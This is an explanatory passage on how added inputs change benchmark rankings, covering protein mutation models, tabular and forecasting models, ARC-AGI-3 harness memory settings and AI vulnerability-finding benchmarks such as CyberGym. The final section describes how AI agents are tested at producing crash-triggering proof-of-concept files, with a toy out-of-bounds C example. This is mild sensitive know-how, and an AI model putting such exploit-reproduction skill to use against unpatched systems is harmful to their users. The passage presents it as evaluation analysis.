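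The reason is how the zero-shot score works. Larger models tend to give the original sequence a higher probability. The score couldn't rank mutations for a model that gave every amino acid the same probability, because every mutation would score zero. It also couldn't rank them for a model that gave the original amino acid a probability of 1 everywhere, because every mutation would score as infinitely bad.

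Hou and colleagues found that performance usually peaks between these extremes, when the model gives the original amino acid a probability of about 0.3. For proteins in that range, all sizes of ESM-2 did about equally well. On PTEN, a human protein, the model with 150 million parameters reached correlations of 0.55 and 0.46 in two scans, while the smallest and largest models both stayed below 0.3.

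More training data has not reliably helped either. In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) tested 14 models trained the same way on yearly snapshots of a sequence database from 2011 to 2024. The best year's model averaged 0.38, and scores fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained about a billion sequences. But scores on one bacterial protein rose from about 0.25 to above 0.6 over the period, and the researchers don't conclude that more data is useless.

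By contrast, RSALOR needs no large language model. It combines how evolutionarily conserved a position is with how exposed it is in the structure. Its average of 0.465 is higher than that of every sequence-only method Tan and colleagues list. *protein lms* (2026), a researcher's blog post, summarizes an earlier analysis in which Pascal Notin also found that simple methods combining alignments and structures outperform language models with billions of parameters.

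On ProteinGym, added inputs explain the gap better than scale does. However, the results on model size come from measuring what a model knows only through the probabilities it assigns. A large model may have learned something useful about a protein that this score doesn't capture.

### Viral proteins change the order

The difference between inputs is larger for viruses. These are the official ProteinGym scores for human and viral proteins, again from Tan and colleagues.

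| Method | Input | Human proteins | Viral proteins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESM-2 (650M) | Sequence | 0.457 | 0.261 |
| ProGen3 (3B) | Sequence | 0.410 | 0.414 |
| GEMME | Alignment | 0.469 | 0.472 |
| ESM-IF1 | Structure | 0.417 | 0.389 |
| SaProt (650M) | Sequence, structure | 0.478 | 0.320 |
| ProSST | Sequence, structure | 0.516 | 0.454 |
| VenusREM2 | All three | 0.562 | 0.540 |

ESM-2 scores only 0.012 below GEMME on human proteins but 0.211 below it on viral ones. SaProt and ProSST, which use a structure as well as the sequence, both score above GEMME on human proteins and below it on viral ones. VenusREM2 scores highest on both groups.

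One cause is the training data. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) counted about 119 groups of similar proteins from cellular organisms for every viral group in the database used to train the ESM models. The model with 300 million parameters could reconstruct roughly 5% of human-virus proteins about as well as ordinary cellular proteins, and the model with 6 billion parameters could do so for roughly 17%. Reconstruction improved greatly for some virus families and hardly at all for others.

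The missing alignment can explain at most part of ESM-2's low score, because ProGen3 also takes only the sequence as input and does as well on viruses as on human proteins. The choice of training data and training method matters too.

*ViroGym* (Zhou, Golob and colleagues, 2026) tested single-sequence models on 79 viral scans. It reports the absolute value of the Spearman correlation, so a model that gets the order backwards also scores well, and the numbers aren't directly comparable with ProteinGym's. Using the signed correlation gave almost the same ranking of models.

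| Method | Average absolute correlation |
| --- | --- |
| ProGen2 | 0.293 |
| Tranception | 0.274 |
| VESPAl | 0.256 |
| BLOSUM62 | 0.213 |
| ESM-1 | 0.198 |
| ESM-2 | 0.173 |

BLOSUM62 is a fixed table from 1992 that rates how readily one amino acid replaces another in related proteins. It uses no information about the specific protein being assessed, but it beat the ESM models.

ViroGym can't show whether methods that use an alignment or a structure would have done better. Zhou and colleagues left them out because a good alignment may not exist early in an outbreak. They also used only models whose training data ended before 2021, to reduce the chance that the data included the test sequences.

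ESM-2's average also depended on the scoring method, ranging from 0.091 to 0.168 across seven ways of turning the same model's output into a score. That range is wider than some of the gaps between model families in the table, so a low score may partly reflect a poor scoring method.

Studies that compare alignment-based models with language models on viruses don't fully agree. *Alignment-Based and Protein Foundation Models for Viral Evolution, Vaccines and Vectors* (Gurev, 2024) found that alignment-based models beat sequence-only ones, and that the best alignment-based model matched a version of SaProt that reads structures. A follow-up, *Sequence-Based Protein Models for the Prediction of Mutations Across Priority Viruses* (Gurev, 2025), found that alignment-based models and language models were level overall, though each did better on some viruses and properties. A hybrid of the two beat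 both.

The later *Evaluating variant effect prediction across viruses*, which covers 45 proteins and more than 340,000 variants, found that language models do substantially worse than alignment-based models, even when few related sequences are available. This fits the ProteinGym scores for proteins with few relatives, though the size of the gap depends on which models and viruses a study includes.

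### Giving every model the same inputs

A skeptic could object that these rankings mostly reflect which models can use the inputs supplied. ESM-2 cannot read a structure, so losing to ProSST on a test that supplies one is weak evidence of what ESM-2 has learned about proteins.

Tan and colleagues' main experiment tests this objection well. They used the same added evidence to adjust the scores from 71 combinations of model and scoring method, leaving the models unchanged. Their software mixes each model's scores with the amino-acid frequencies in an alignment. It then corrects for the model's general bias toward certain amino acids, and reduces the predicted effects where a position is unusually exposed or the structure is uncertain.

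The table gives average correlations before and after adding an input. VenusMutHub contains 905 smaller biochemical experiments, and VenusViroHub contains 89 viral scans. Masked models predict hidden amino acids and autoregressive models predict the next one, both from the sequence alone. Inverse-folding models, such as ESM-IF1, predict a sequence that fits a structure.

| Family | ProteinGym | VenusMutHub | VenusViroHub |
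| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence and structure | 0.450 → 0.485 | 0.172 → 0.214 | 0.215 → 0.280 |
| Inverse folding | 0.382 → 0.447 | 0.210 → 0.256 | 0.271 → 0.307 |
| Masked | 0.359 → 0.440 | 0.134 → 0.196 | 0.072 → 0.222 |
| Autoregressive | 0.302 → 0.410 | 0.102 → 0.182 | 0.099 → 0.206 |

All 71 combinations improved on all three benchmarks, and the sequence-only families improved most. The gap between the best and worst families fell by about half on ProteinGym and VenusViroHub, and by about a third on VenusMutHub. So the objection is partly right, because much of the lead came from an input that other models could benefit from too.

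The leading family stayed in front on all three benchmarks. The order below it changed only on VenusViroHub, where masked models went from 0.027 behind autoregressive models to 0.016 ahead.

Even that reversal is only partly an effect of new inputs. Mixing in the alignment accounted for only about 36% of the average gain on VenusViroHub. Some of the rest came from correcting the models' general biases, which uses only their own output. The masked models may have moved ahead partly because the software fixed a problem with how their scores were calculated.

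The experiment also can't show how good the sequence-only models would be if their developers had trained them with alignments and structures. Adjusting the scores afterwards is easier than retraining, but it probably understates what such models could do.

How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a tool for proteins with known structures should count the ability to read a structure as a real advantage. Someone asking what a model learned from sequences should use the sequence-only scores, or give every model the same extra evidence.

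### Column names in tables

Tables offer a simpler example, because one standard method can't use the added input, which is the column names. Suppose a table of pump readings labels a column "bearing temperature" in one test and "column 7" in another. Boosted decision trees learn only from the numbers in labeled rows, so hiding the names doesn't change their predictions. A language model can guess from the name that a hot bearing is a bad sign before seeing any labeled rows.

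TabLLM, a method from 2022, turns each row of a table into text and asks a language model for the label. On most of the nine public datasets in its main test, it beat chance without any labeled rows, which a decision tree needs in order to learn. Its advantage was greatest with very few labeled rows, and tree methods became strong competitors as the number grew. When the researchers gave the columns the wrong names, it did the most harm when labeled rows were scarce.

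When the columns are numerical and no rows are labeled, the language model beats the trees only if the column names are visible. Without the names, both methods perform at chance. With many labeled rows, the trees can do better whether or not the names are visible. Which method is better can therefore depend more on the number of labeled rows than on the names.

Columns of free text, such as repair notes, make it harder to compare language models fairly with tree-based models. A designer can drop the text, treat each distinct note as a category, or have a language model convert the notes into numbers that the trees can read. Under the first two options, the trees get little of the content. Under the third they get much of it, so any lead the tested language model still has is better evidence that it handles the table itself well.

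### Covariates in time series

A *covariate* is extra information that may help predict a series, such as a weather forecast for predicting electricity demand. Many general-purpose forecasting models use only the past values of the series.

fev-bench, which Amazon researchers released in 2025, contains 100 forecasting tasks, 46 of them with covariates. Chronos-2, also from Amazon, can read covariates without further training on the task. At its release it came first on fev-bench and on two other benchmarks that mostly use single series. Its lead was widest on tasks with covariates, so the added input increased the gap without changing which model came first.

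The Amazon team also ran Chronos-2 on each series separately, without covariates or related series. This ablation used only one model, so differences between models couldn't affect the comparison. The extra information helped most on the tasks with covariates and much less elsewhere.

The skeptic's objection applies here too, since models that can't use covariates had to forecast without them. But Chronos-2 also led where covariates mattered little, so its first place didn't depend on them.

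### The crowd's forecast as an input

In forecasting questions, the added input can be almost the answer. ForecastBench, a 2024 benchmark, asks for the probability of future events. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where a crowd has already made a forecast. ForecastBench records that forecast, the *freeze value*, when it fixes the set of questions, and tests models with and without it.

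An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose the crowd gives an event a probability of 0.8 and it happens.

| Model | Forecast alone | Brier score | Forecast with crowd's value | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.80 (copies the crowd) | 0.040 |
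| B | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.75 (averages with its own) | 0.063 |

B forecasts better than A on its own, but A does better when both are given the crowd's forecast. A's win shows that it is good at choosing which source to rely on, which is useful in practice, but not that it can work out a forecast from evidence. A fair baseline for this condition is the crowd's score, because a model that can't beat it hasn't improved on the forecast it was given.

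In the original ForecastBench study, expert human forecasters beat the best language model on a shared set of 200 questions, even though the best model runs included the freeze values. Adding this input therefore didn't put the models ahead of the experts. The models were from 2024, so the result doesn't show how current models compare with experts.

### How often do rankings reverse?

A collection of cases can't show how common reversals are, because people write about the striking ones. In *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking*, Kendiukhov (2026) counted them systematically for methods that infer gene regulatory networks, which are maps of which genes control which others. The methods infer these networks from measurements of gene activity in single cells, and a benchmark compares each inferred network with a reference network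 of known links.

Kendiukhov compared methods in pairs. A pair's ranking reverses when the method that scores higher under one protocol scores lower under another. The study changed four parts of the protocol.

| What changed | Role in the test | Reversals | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tissue | Input data | 26 of 135 | 19.3% |
| Candidate gene pairs | Options scored | 22 of 135 | 16.3% |
| Reference network | Answer key | 34 of 106 | 32.1% |
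| Matching of gene names | Scoring | 0 of 165 | 0.0% |

Most pairs kept their order, whereas random rankings would reverse about half of them. The most disruptive change was to the answer key, which isn't an input.

Only the choice of tissue is clearly a choice of input, because it determines the gene-activity data that the methods analyze. The candidate pairs are a borderline case, because they resemble the options in a multiple-choice question but here mainly determine which predictions count. Switching from kidney to lung replaces one set of data with another, so the 19.3% isn't an estimate of how often *adding* an input reverses a ranking.

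The tissue figure is an average of very different rates. Reversals occurred in 4.4% of comparisons when all gene pairs counted and in 31.1% with the narrowest set of candidates.

The study also covers only six methods. Some of them are random baselines, whose order relative to each other can change by luck. The 135 comparisons reuse the same methods, so they provide less evidence than 135 independent comparisons would.

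Kendiukhov also reports that every reversal between candidate sets involved a change in how well the methods distinguish real links from false ones, not just a change in the share of real links. But this follows from the study's definitions, because Kendiukhov defines the difference between two methods as that share multiplied by a measure of their relative ability. The share is always positive, so only a change in relative ability can reverse which method is better.

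Tan and colleagues report average scores for the four model families on each of ProteinGym's five properties, before and after adding the alignment and structure evidence. Comparing each of the six pairs of families on each property gives 30 comparisons. Adding the evidence reversed the order in two of them, or about 7%. On expression, masked models overtook inverse-folding models after starting 0.013 behind. On stability, inverse-folding models took first place from the models that use both sequence and structure, after starting 0.001 behind.

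These are averages over families, and individual models probably change rank more often. Both reversals began with a small gap, as did the one on VenusViroHub. This is expected, because an added input can reverse a ranking only if it helps the trailing method by more than the original gap. An evaluator with limited time should therefore rerun the closest pairs first, along with any pair where only one method can read the new input.

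## What happens when a test hides an agent's earlier reasoning?

Alignments, structures and crowd forecasts come from outside the model, but an agent also relies on its own earlier reasoning. The harness determines how much of that reasoning the agent gets back. In 2026, testers showed how much this can matter by running the same models under different harnesses on a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3.

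### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes tests of progress toward human-level AI, launched the benchmark in March 2026. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games: 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition.

Each game is a series of levels that build on earlier ones. At every turn the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nothing changes between turns. The agent isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, so it has to work out the rules by experimenting and use them on later levels. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed.

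The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the median person who completed the level scores 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The score is capped slightly above human performance. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

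The total therefore depends on both how many levels an agent finishes and how many actions it uses, so it isn't the share of games won. On a five-level game, a score of about 38% could mean that the agent finished every level with 1.6 times as many actions as a human, or that it finished only the first three levels, almost perfectly. Forgetting also lowers the score, because an agent that repeats an experiment uses up actions without learning anything new.

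### What the harness threw away

Current models usually write private reasoning before they reply. In the official harness, the model received each frame as text, reasoned about it, and replied with an action and optional notes. The model's instructions included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," but didn't mention that the harness would delete the private reasoning after every action.

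Suppose a model works out that one key turns a bucket and that it should line up the bucket before pouring. On the next turn, it can see that it pressed the key, but it can see its plan only if it wrote the plan in its reply.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most about 42 frames. Attempts can run much longer. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 discovered an important rule at step 227.

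### What people read into the low scores

At launch, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. In May, ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 160 replays by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It identified three kinds of failure. Models noticed what an action did but didn't turn it into a general rule, they mistook the game for a familiar one such as Breakout, and they completed a level without learning anything they could use on the next.

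The study also found that Opus 4.7 settled on wrong theories, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any. In one game GPT-5.5 correctly described a mirror effect, then kept going back to ideas from Tetris, Frogger and Pong. The press treated such findings as facts about the models' minds, as in The Decoder's article *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of OpenAI's next model, scored 7.8%. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, called the score "scandalous" for a model so good at mathematics and code. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) presented as a sign of strong logical reasoning.

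The foundation had considered whether its interface was holding models back. Before the launch, it tried harnesses that researchers had built around a few of the games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0% with or without one. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concluded that neither the models' perception of the frames nor the format of the interface was a limiting factor.

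The 97.1% result shows that the model could read the frames. But a custom harness can change both a model's strategy and what it remembers, so the official harness's handling of memory may still have hurt performance.

### OpenAI turns on two settings

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tested this at the end of July by turning on two settings, retained reasoning and compaction. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see its earlier plans and the reasons for them. *Compaction* replaces older material with a summary when the conversation gets too long, where the harness would otherwise delete it. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

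On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens, the small pieces of text that models write. Each move required less reasoning because the model could build on its earlier reasoning instead of starting over. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

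The model was the same in both runs, so better training can't explain the gain. But OpenAI gives no score for either setting alone, so we can't tell how much each contributed. OpenAI also changed the length limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens. That probably made little difference, because most of the text is grids in which each character is one token.

The Decoder's headline about the result, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, is misleading. The article compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two models were tested on different games and with different harnesses.

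| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Retained reasoning and compaction | Public | 38.3% |

This table doesn't show whether Sol would have beaten Opus 5 on the semi-private games. Sol would have scored about 22% and lost if the settings had multiplied its score there by the same factor as on the public games, but about 33% and won if they had added the same 25 points. Opus 5 might also have gained from similar settings.

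Even the two semi-private scores aren't fully comparable. Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks, while Opus 5 ran at least one step lower because testing time was short. The Decoder also describes a dispute over whether the foundation tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface had. If it did, part of Opus 5's 22-point lead came from the difference in interfaces.

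### Equal treatment or normal use?

The foundation argues for a generic harness so that every model faces the same conditions. If each company could tune the software around its model, a high score might reflect the engineers' skill rather than the model's. OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings customers use, and that no one runs a model that loses its reasoning after every action.

Both arguments are reasonable, but identical treatment can still favor one model over another. Deleting private reasoning does more harm to a model that keeps its plans there than to one that writes them in its replies.

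According to The Decoder, ARC Prize Foundation co-founder François Chollet responded that harnesses are off limits if they are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings if their makers didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. Retained reasoning and compaction meet both conditions.

Schema, a harness built for these games, has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, after earlier scores of 13.3% and 38.3%. They reran games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which accounts for some of the gain. The rest shows how well Sol plays when given a good method for learning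 unfamiliar games, but finding such a method is much of what the benchmark is supposed to test.

Other cases are harder to classify. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run with a general toolkit that developers use for ordinary products. The toolkit itself would pass Chollet's test. But the foundation also worries about people configuring a general tool after studying the public games, and readers can't tell from the tool's name whether that happened.

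Chollet acknowledged that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he considers this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". Such reporting is enough for a customer, who buys the model and its settings together, but not for a researcher who wants to know which model learns better, because one company may just have a better way of summarizing old conversations.

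### One model scores 62.7% and 99.9%

In September the foundation began reporting two results. Its *Standard harness* gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its *Provider Adapter harness* uses the model provider's own features for managing a conversation, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for OpenAI's next model on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

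| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

People usually quote the best score in each column, 62.7% and 99.9%, which come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low effort. The most expensive adapter run also cost less than the cheapest Standard run, about $23,000 compared with about $26,000.

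With the adapter, effort hardly affects the scores, although they are so close to 100% that there is little room for a difference. Under the Standard harness, the model probably spent much of its extra thinking working out things it had already worked out. Someone who saw only the Standard column would conclude that these games demand a lot of thinking before each move.

Oddly, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to think in its reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may do the same thinking privately and lose it. Chance may also account for some of the difference, since ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once.

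Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Astra's score comes from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. But its title overstates the harness's role. On the Standard harness alone, OpenAI's models improved from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, a larger gain than the 37 points between Astra's two best scores. Nobody has published Sol's result on the semi-private games with the adapter, so it's unclear exactly how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from its memory.

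### The order depends on the harness

By November, the choice of harness also determined which model ranked first. The Standard scores here are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results the foundation released on December 4.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

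Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points on the Standard harness but trails it by about 2 with the adapter. Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary table that doesn't name the harness. That score was almost certainly achieved with the adapter, since it is far above Fable's Standard score.

That summary table can mislead anyone trying to follow progress over time. Its single ARC-AGI-3 column lists GPT-5.6's 7.78% from July and GPT-6's 99.95% from September as if they came from the same test.

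Only the Standard column compares models under identical conditions. The adapter column compares each company's model together with its memory features, and it now barely distinguishes the leaders. The three models' scores span only 2.5 points there, compared with 31 on the Standard harness.

Scores on the Standard harness partly reflect how well a model takes notes. ARC Prize says Astra invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 had also translated the games into algebraic notation, which was new behavior for a model at the time. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to better reasoning. But the harness deletes everything except a model's notes, and concise notation lets the model keep more of its findings, so the lead may partly reflect better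 notes.

Whether this is a flaw depends on whether note-taking is part of the ability being tested. The foundation believes a future human-level AI should be able to win under these conditions, and choosing what to remember is arguably part of learning. But the human testers didn't have to write down every thought they wanted to keep. A model that understands a game but takes poor notes still gets a low score.

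### Rereading the early failures

The conclusion that Sol couldn't learn a game over time held up worst, because Sol learned much better once it could see its own earlier reasoning. The foundation had also expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games, but with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

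The May study of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is harder to judge, because neither model has a published rerun with its reasoning retained. GPT-5.5 kept returning to Tetris and Pong after finding the right idea, as one would expect from a model that couldn't see why it had rejected them. Its replays are also weak evidence about its official score, because they come from a separate mode that prompted the model to explain itself. The foundation used that mode because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test.

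Some of Opus 4.7's errors look less like forgetting. In one game, it completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It carried that belief into the second level and never recovered. Better memory would have preserved the false belief too, so the diagnosis of a reasoning error may well be right here.

The harness does not fully explain Sol's low score. With both settings on, Sol still scored about 10 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

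An agent may not need its full private reasoning to play well if it has another good way to keep its findings. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open-source model that writes confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts to files, which remain available when older parts of the conversation are gone. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the foundation's competition while running on a single graphics processor. That score isn't comparable with those in the tables above, and Frieder credits it to many design and training choices together. But files like these have an advantage over a company's hidden reasoning state, because an evaluator can read what the agent had recorded when it chose each move.

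## How much of a cyber score comes from the context and hints supplied?

A harness can withhold what an agent has already worked out. In a cybersecurity test, the tester also decides how much to tell the model about the vulnerability it is looking for. A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker can use, for example to crash a program or read private data. The model may receive one small piece of code, a whole program, a description of the flaw, or even the fix for it. People often call success under any of these conditions "finding vulnerabilities", although some of the conditions test something else.

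### Judging a function without its caller

Programs are made up of functions, named pieces of code that other parts of the program call when they need them. This invented one, in the language C, looks up a pump's reading for one day of the month:

```
int reading_on(int log[31], int day) {
    return log[day - 1];
}
```

Consider a function that looks up a day's entry in a 31-entry log without checking the day number. The function is safe if the calling code takes the day from a calendar with 31 boxes. But if the caller passes on any number that a visitor types into a web page, someone who enters 40 may get whatever the computer stores past the end of the log. A model that sees only the function can't tell which of these callers it has, so it can't tell whether the function is safe.

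*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning, all from leading journals and conferences. In 88% of them, the task was to label a single function as vulnerable or safe.

To test whether a function alone shows if it is vulnerable, researchers drew 100 functions labeled "vulnerable" from each of three popular datasets. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reading them alongside the fixes. Only 151 of the 300 functions contained the flaw. One common reason for the wrong labels was that the datasets count every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable, including those the programmer only adjusted to match the repair. Identifying the flaw in each of the 151 real cases required information from outside the function, usually what another function does or which values the caller can pass in. For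 82 of 90 functions labeled "safe", the researchers could also invent a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.

Risse and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, with no information about the order of the words. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which rewards a model for flagging vulnerable functions and penalizes both misses and false alarms:

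F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

| Dataset | Best published F1 | F1 from word counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 |

BigVul's labels make the 0.96 score even more surprising. In a sample of 100 BigVul functions labeled "vulnerable", only 39 really were. If that sample is typical, a perfect detector would flag only 39% of the functions labeled vulnerable, so its F1 could not exceed about 0.56. A method that scores 0.96 must be predicting something other than real vulnerabilities, perhaps which functions a security fix is likely to touch.

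Risse and colleagues go too far when they call such cues the only plausible explanation for good scores. Elsewhere they acknowledge that they haven't proved the published methods use them, and predictions from word counts score far below the best result on DiverseVul. Their test of whether a function needs context is also strict, because a function passes as self-contained only if its code settles whether it is vulnerable. Code that doesn't settle this can still be evidence. The pump function never checks the day, which is a reason to inspect it before a function that does. In terms of usable information, a function can provide part of a bit about its label.

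### A model that flags everything

A harder test pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version, and a model gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable one and not the repaired one. The two are nearly identical, so a model can't do well just by recognizing the kind of project or the topic of the code.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran seven large models on six sets of pairs and 61 smaller ones on one set. They compared the models with a *null model* that ignores the code and flags every function with the same probability, *p*. It produces these results:

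- both flagged: p²
- both cleared: (1 − p)²
- correct: p(1 − p)
- reversed, with only the repaired version flagged: p(1 − p)

A null model that raises the alarm with probability p, regardless of the code, has an F1 of 2p/(1 + 2p). Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 more than doubles its F1, from 0.29 to 0.62, but the model still gets 16% of pairs right.

A better measure is the net score, the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed ones. It is zero for the null model at every value of *p*. The table shows results for five of the large models on 1,000 pairs.

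| Model | Both flagged | Correct | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.9% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.672 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.0% | 25.4% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.3% | 17.7% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.3% | 20.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.590 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 41.1% | 10.2% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 0.524 |
| Null model that flags everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.667 |

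GPT-5.2 has the best F1 of the five but ranks fourth by net score, and its F1 barely beats that of a model that flags everything. Across all 42 combinations of large model and benchmark, F1 had a correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both functions in a pair but only 0.16 with how often it got the pair right.

The share of correct pairs can also mislead, because it leaves out reversed pairs. A coin flip gets 25% of pairs right, more than 65 of the 68 models do, but it also reverses 25%. Qwen3-8B gets more pairs right than Opus 4.8 but reverses six times as many. For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

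Some pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions can't be judged without the calling code, so low scores might only mean that the functions don't contain enough information. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested this with linear probes on the models' internal representations. On pairs of nearly equal length, a typical probe ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a classifier that used only the words in the code. On the full set of pairs, the six models' answers scored 50% to 57%. This looks like what happened with the biology models, which were given informative DNA but didn't use it.

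But the probe may have learned what a repair looks like, since most repairs add code, such as a check on the day in the pump function. When the repair removed code instead, the probe was right only 55% of the time. Cichoń and Dmitruk also didn't measure how well people do on these pairs, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

### CyberGym's four levels

Giving an agent the whole program solves the problem of the missing caller. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source software projects. The agent receives the code from before the repair and has to produce a *proof of concept*, here an input file that makes the program crash. It can test candidate files on the old version. Its answer counts if the file crashes the old version but not the repaired one.

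The benchmark has four levels, each of which adds information to the one before.

| Level | What the agent receives | Ability tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The vulnerable code | Finding a flaw |
| 1 | Also a description of the flaw | Reproducing a described flaw |
| 2 | Also the report from a crash | Reproducing a flaw with its location given |
| 3 | Also the repair and the repaired code | Working back from a known fix |

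Most published CyberGym scores come from Level 1, the standard test. Level 3 resembles the situation of an attacker who studies a newly published patch to attack people who haven't installed it.

Level 1 descriptions are short, with a median of 24 words, but they reveal a lot about the vulnerability. Wang and colleagues removed vulnerabilities whose descriptions were too vague about the location or cause. One example description names the faulty function and the condition that triggers the crash.

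Finding the flaw may therefore be a small part of the work at Level 1. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran 12 configurations of small models on ten CyberGym tasks. In almost every run they examined, including the failures, the agent named the right function and had the right idea about what was wrong with it. Success depended on using that idea to produce a file that triggered the flaw. Ten tasks can't represent the whole benchmark, but the result is consistent with Level 1 giving the agent a description of the flaw.

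The original results are now mainly of historical interest. Using the OpenHands agent harness, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of tasks at Level 0 and 9.4% at Level 1. The couple of dozen words added at Level 1 nearly tripled its score, and adding the crash report and the repair raised it much further. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on the full Level 1 test, at 17.9%. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a subset of 300 tasks when it used more reasoning.

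*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had passed 85.3% of the Level 1 tasks in one run by November 2026. Part of the increase may come from different limits rather than better models, because GPT-4.1 could take at most 100 steps per task, whereas GLM-5.3 had four hours and no limit on steps. The increase also doesn't show how much agents have improved at Level 0, where nobody tells them what to look for.

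### Discoveries that earn no points

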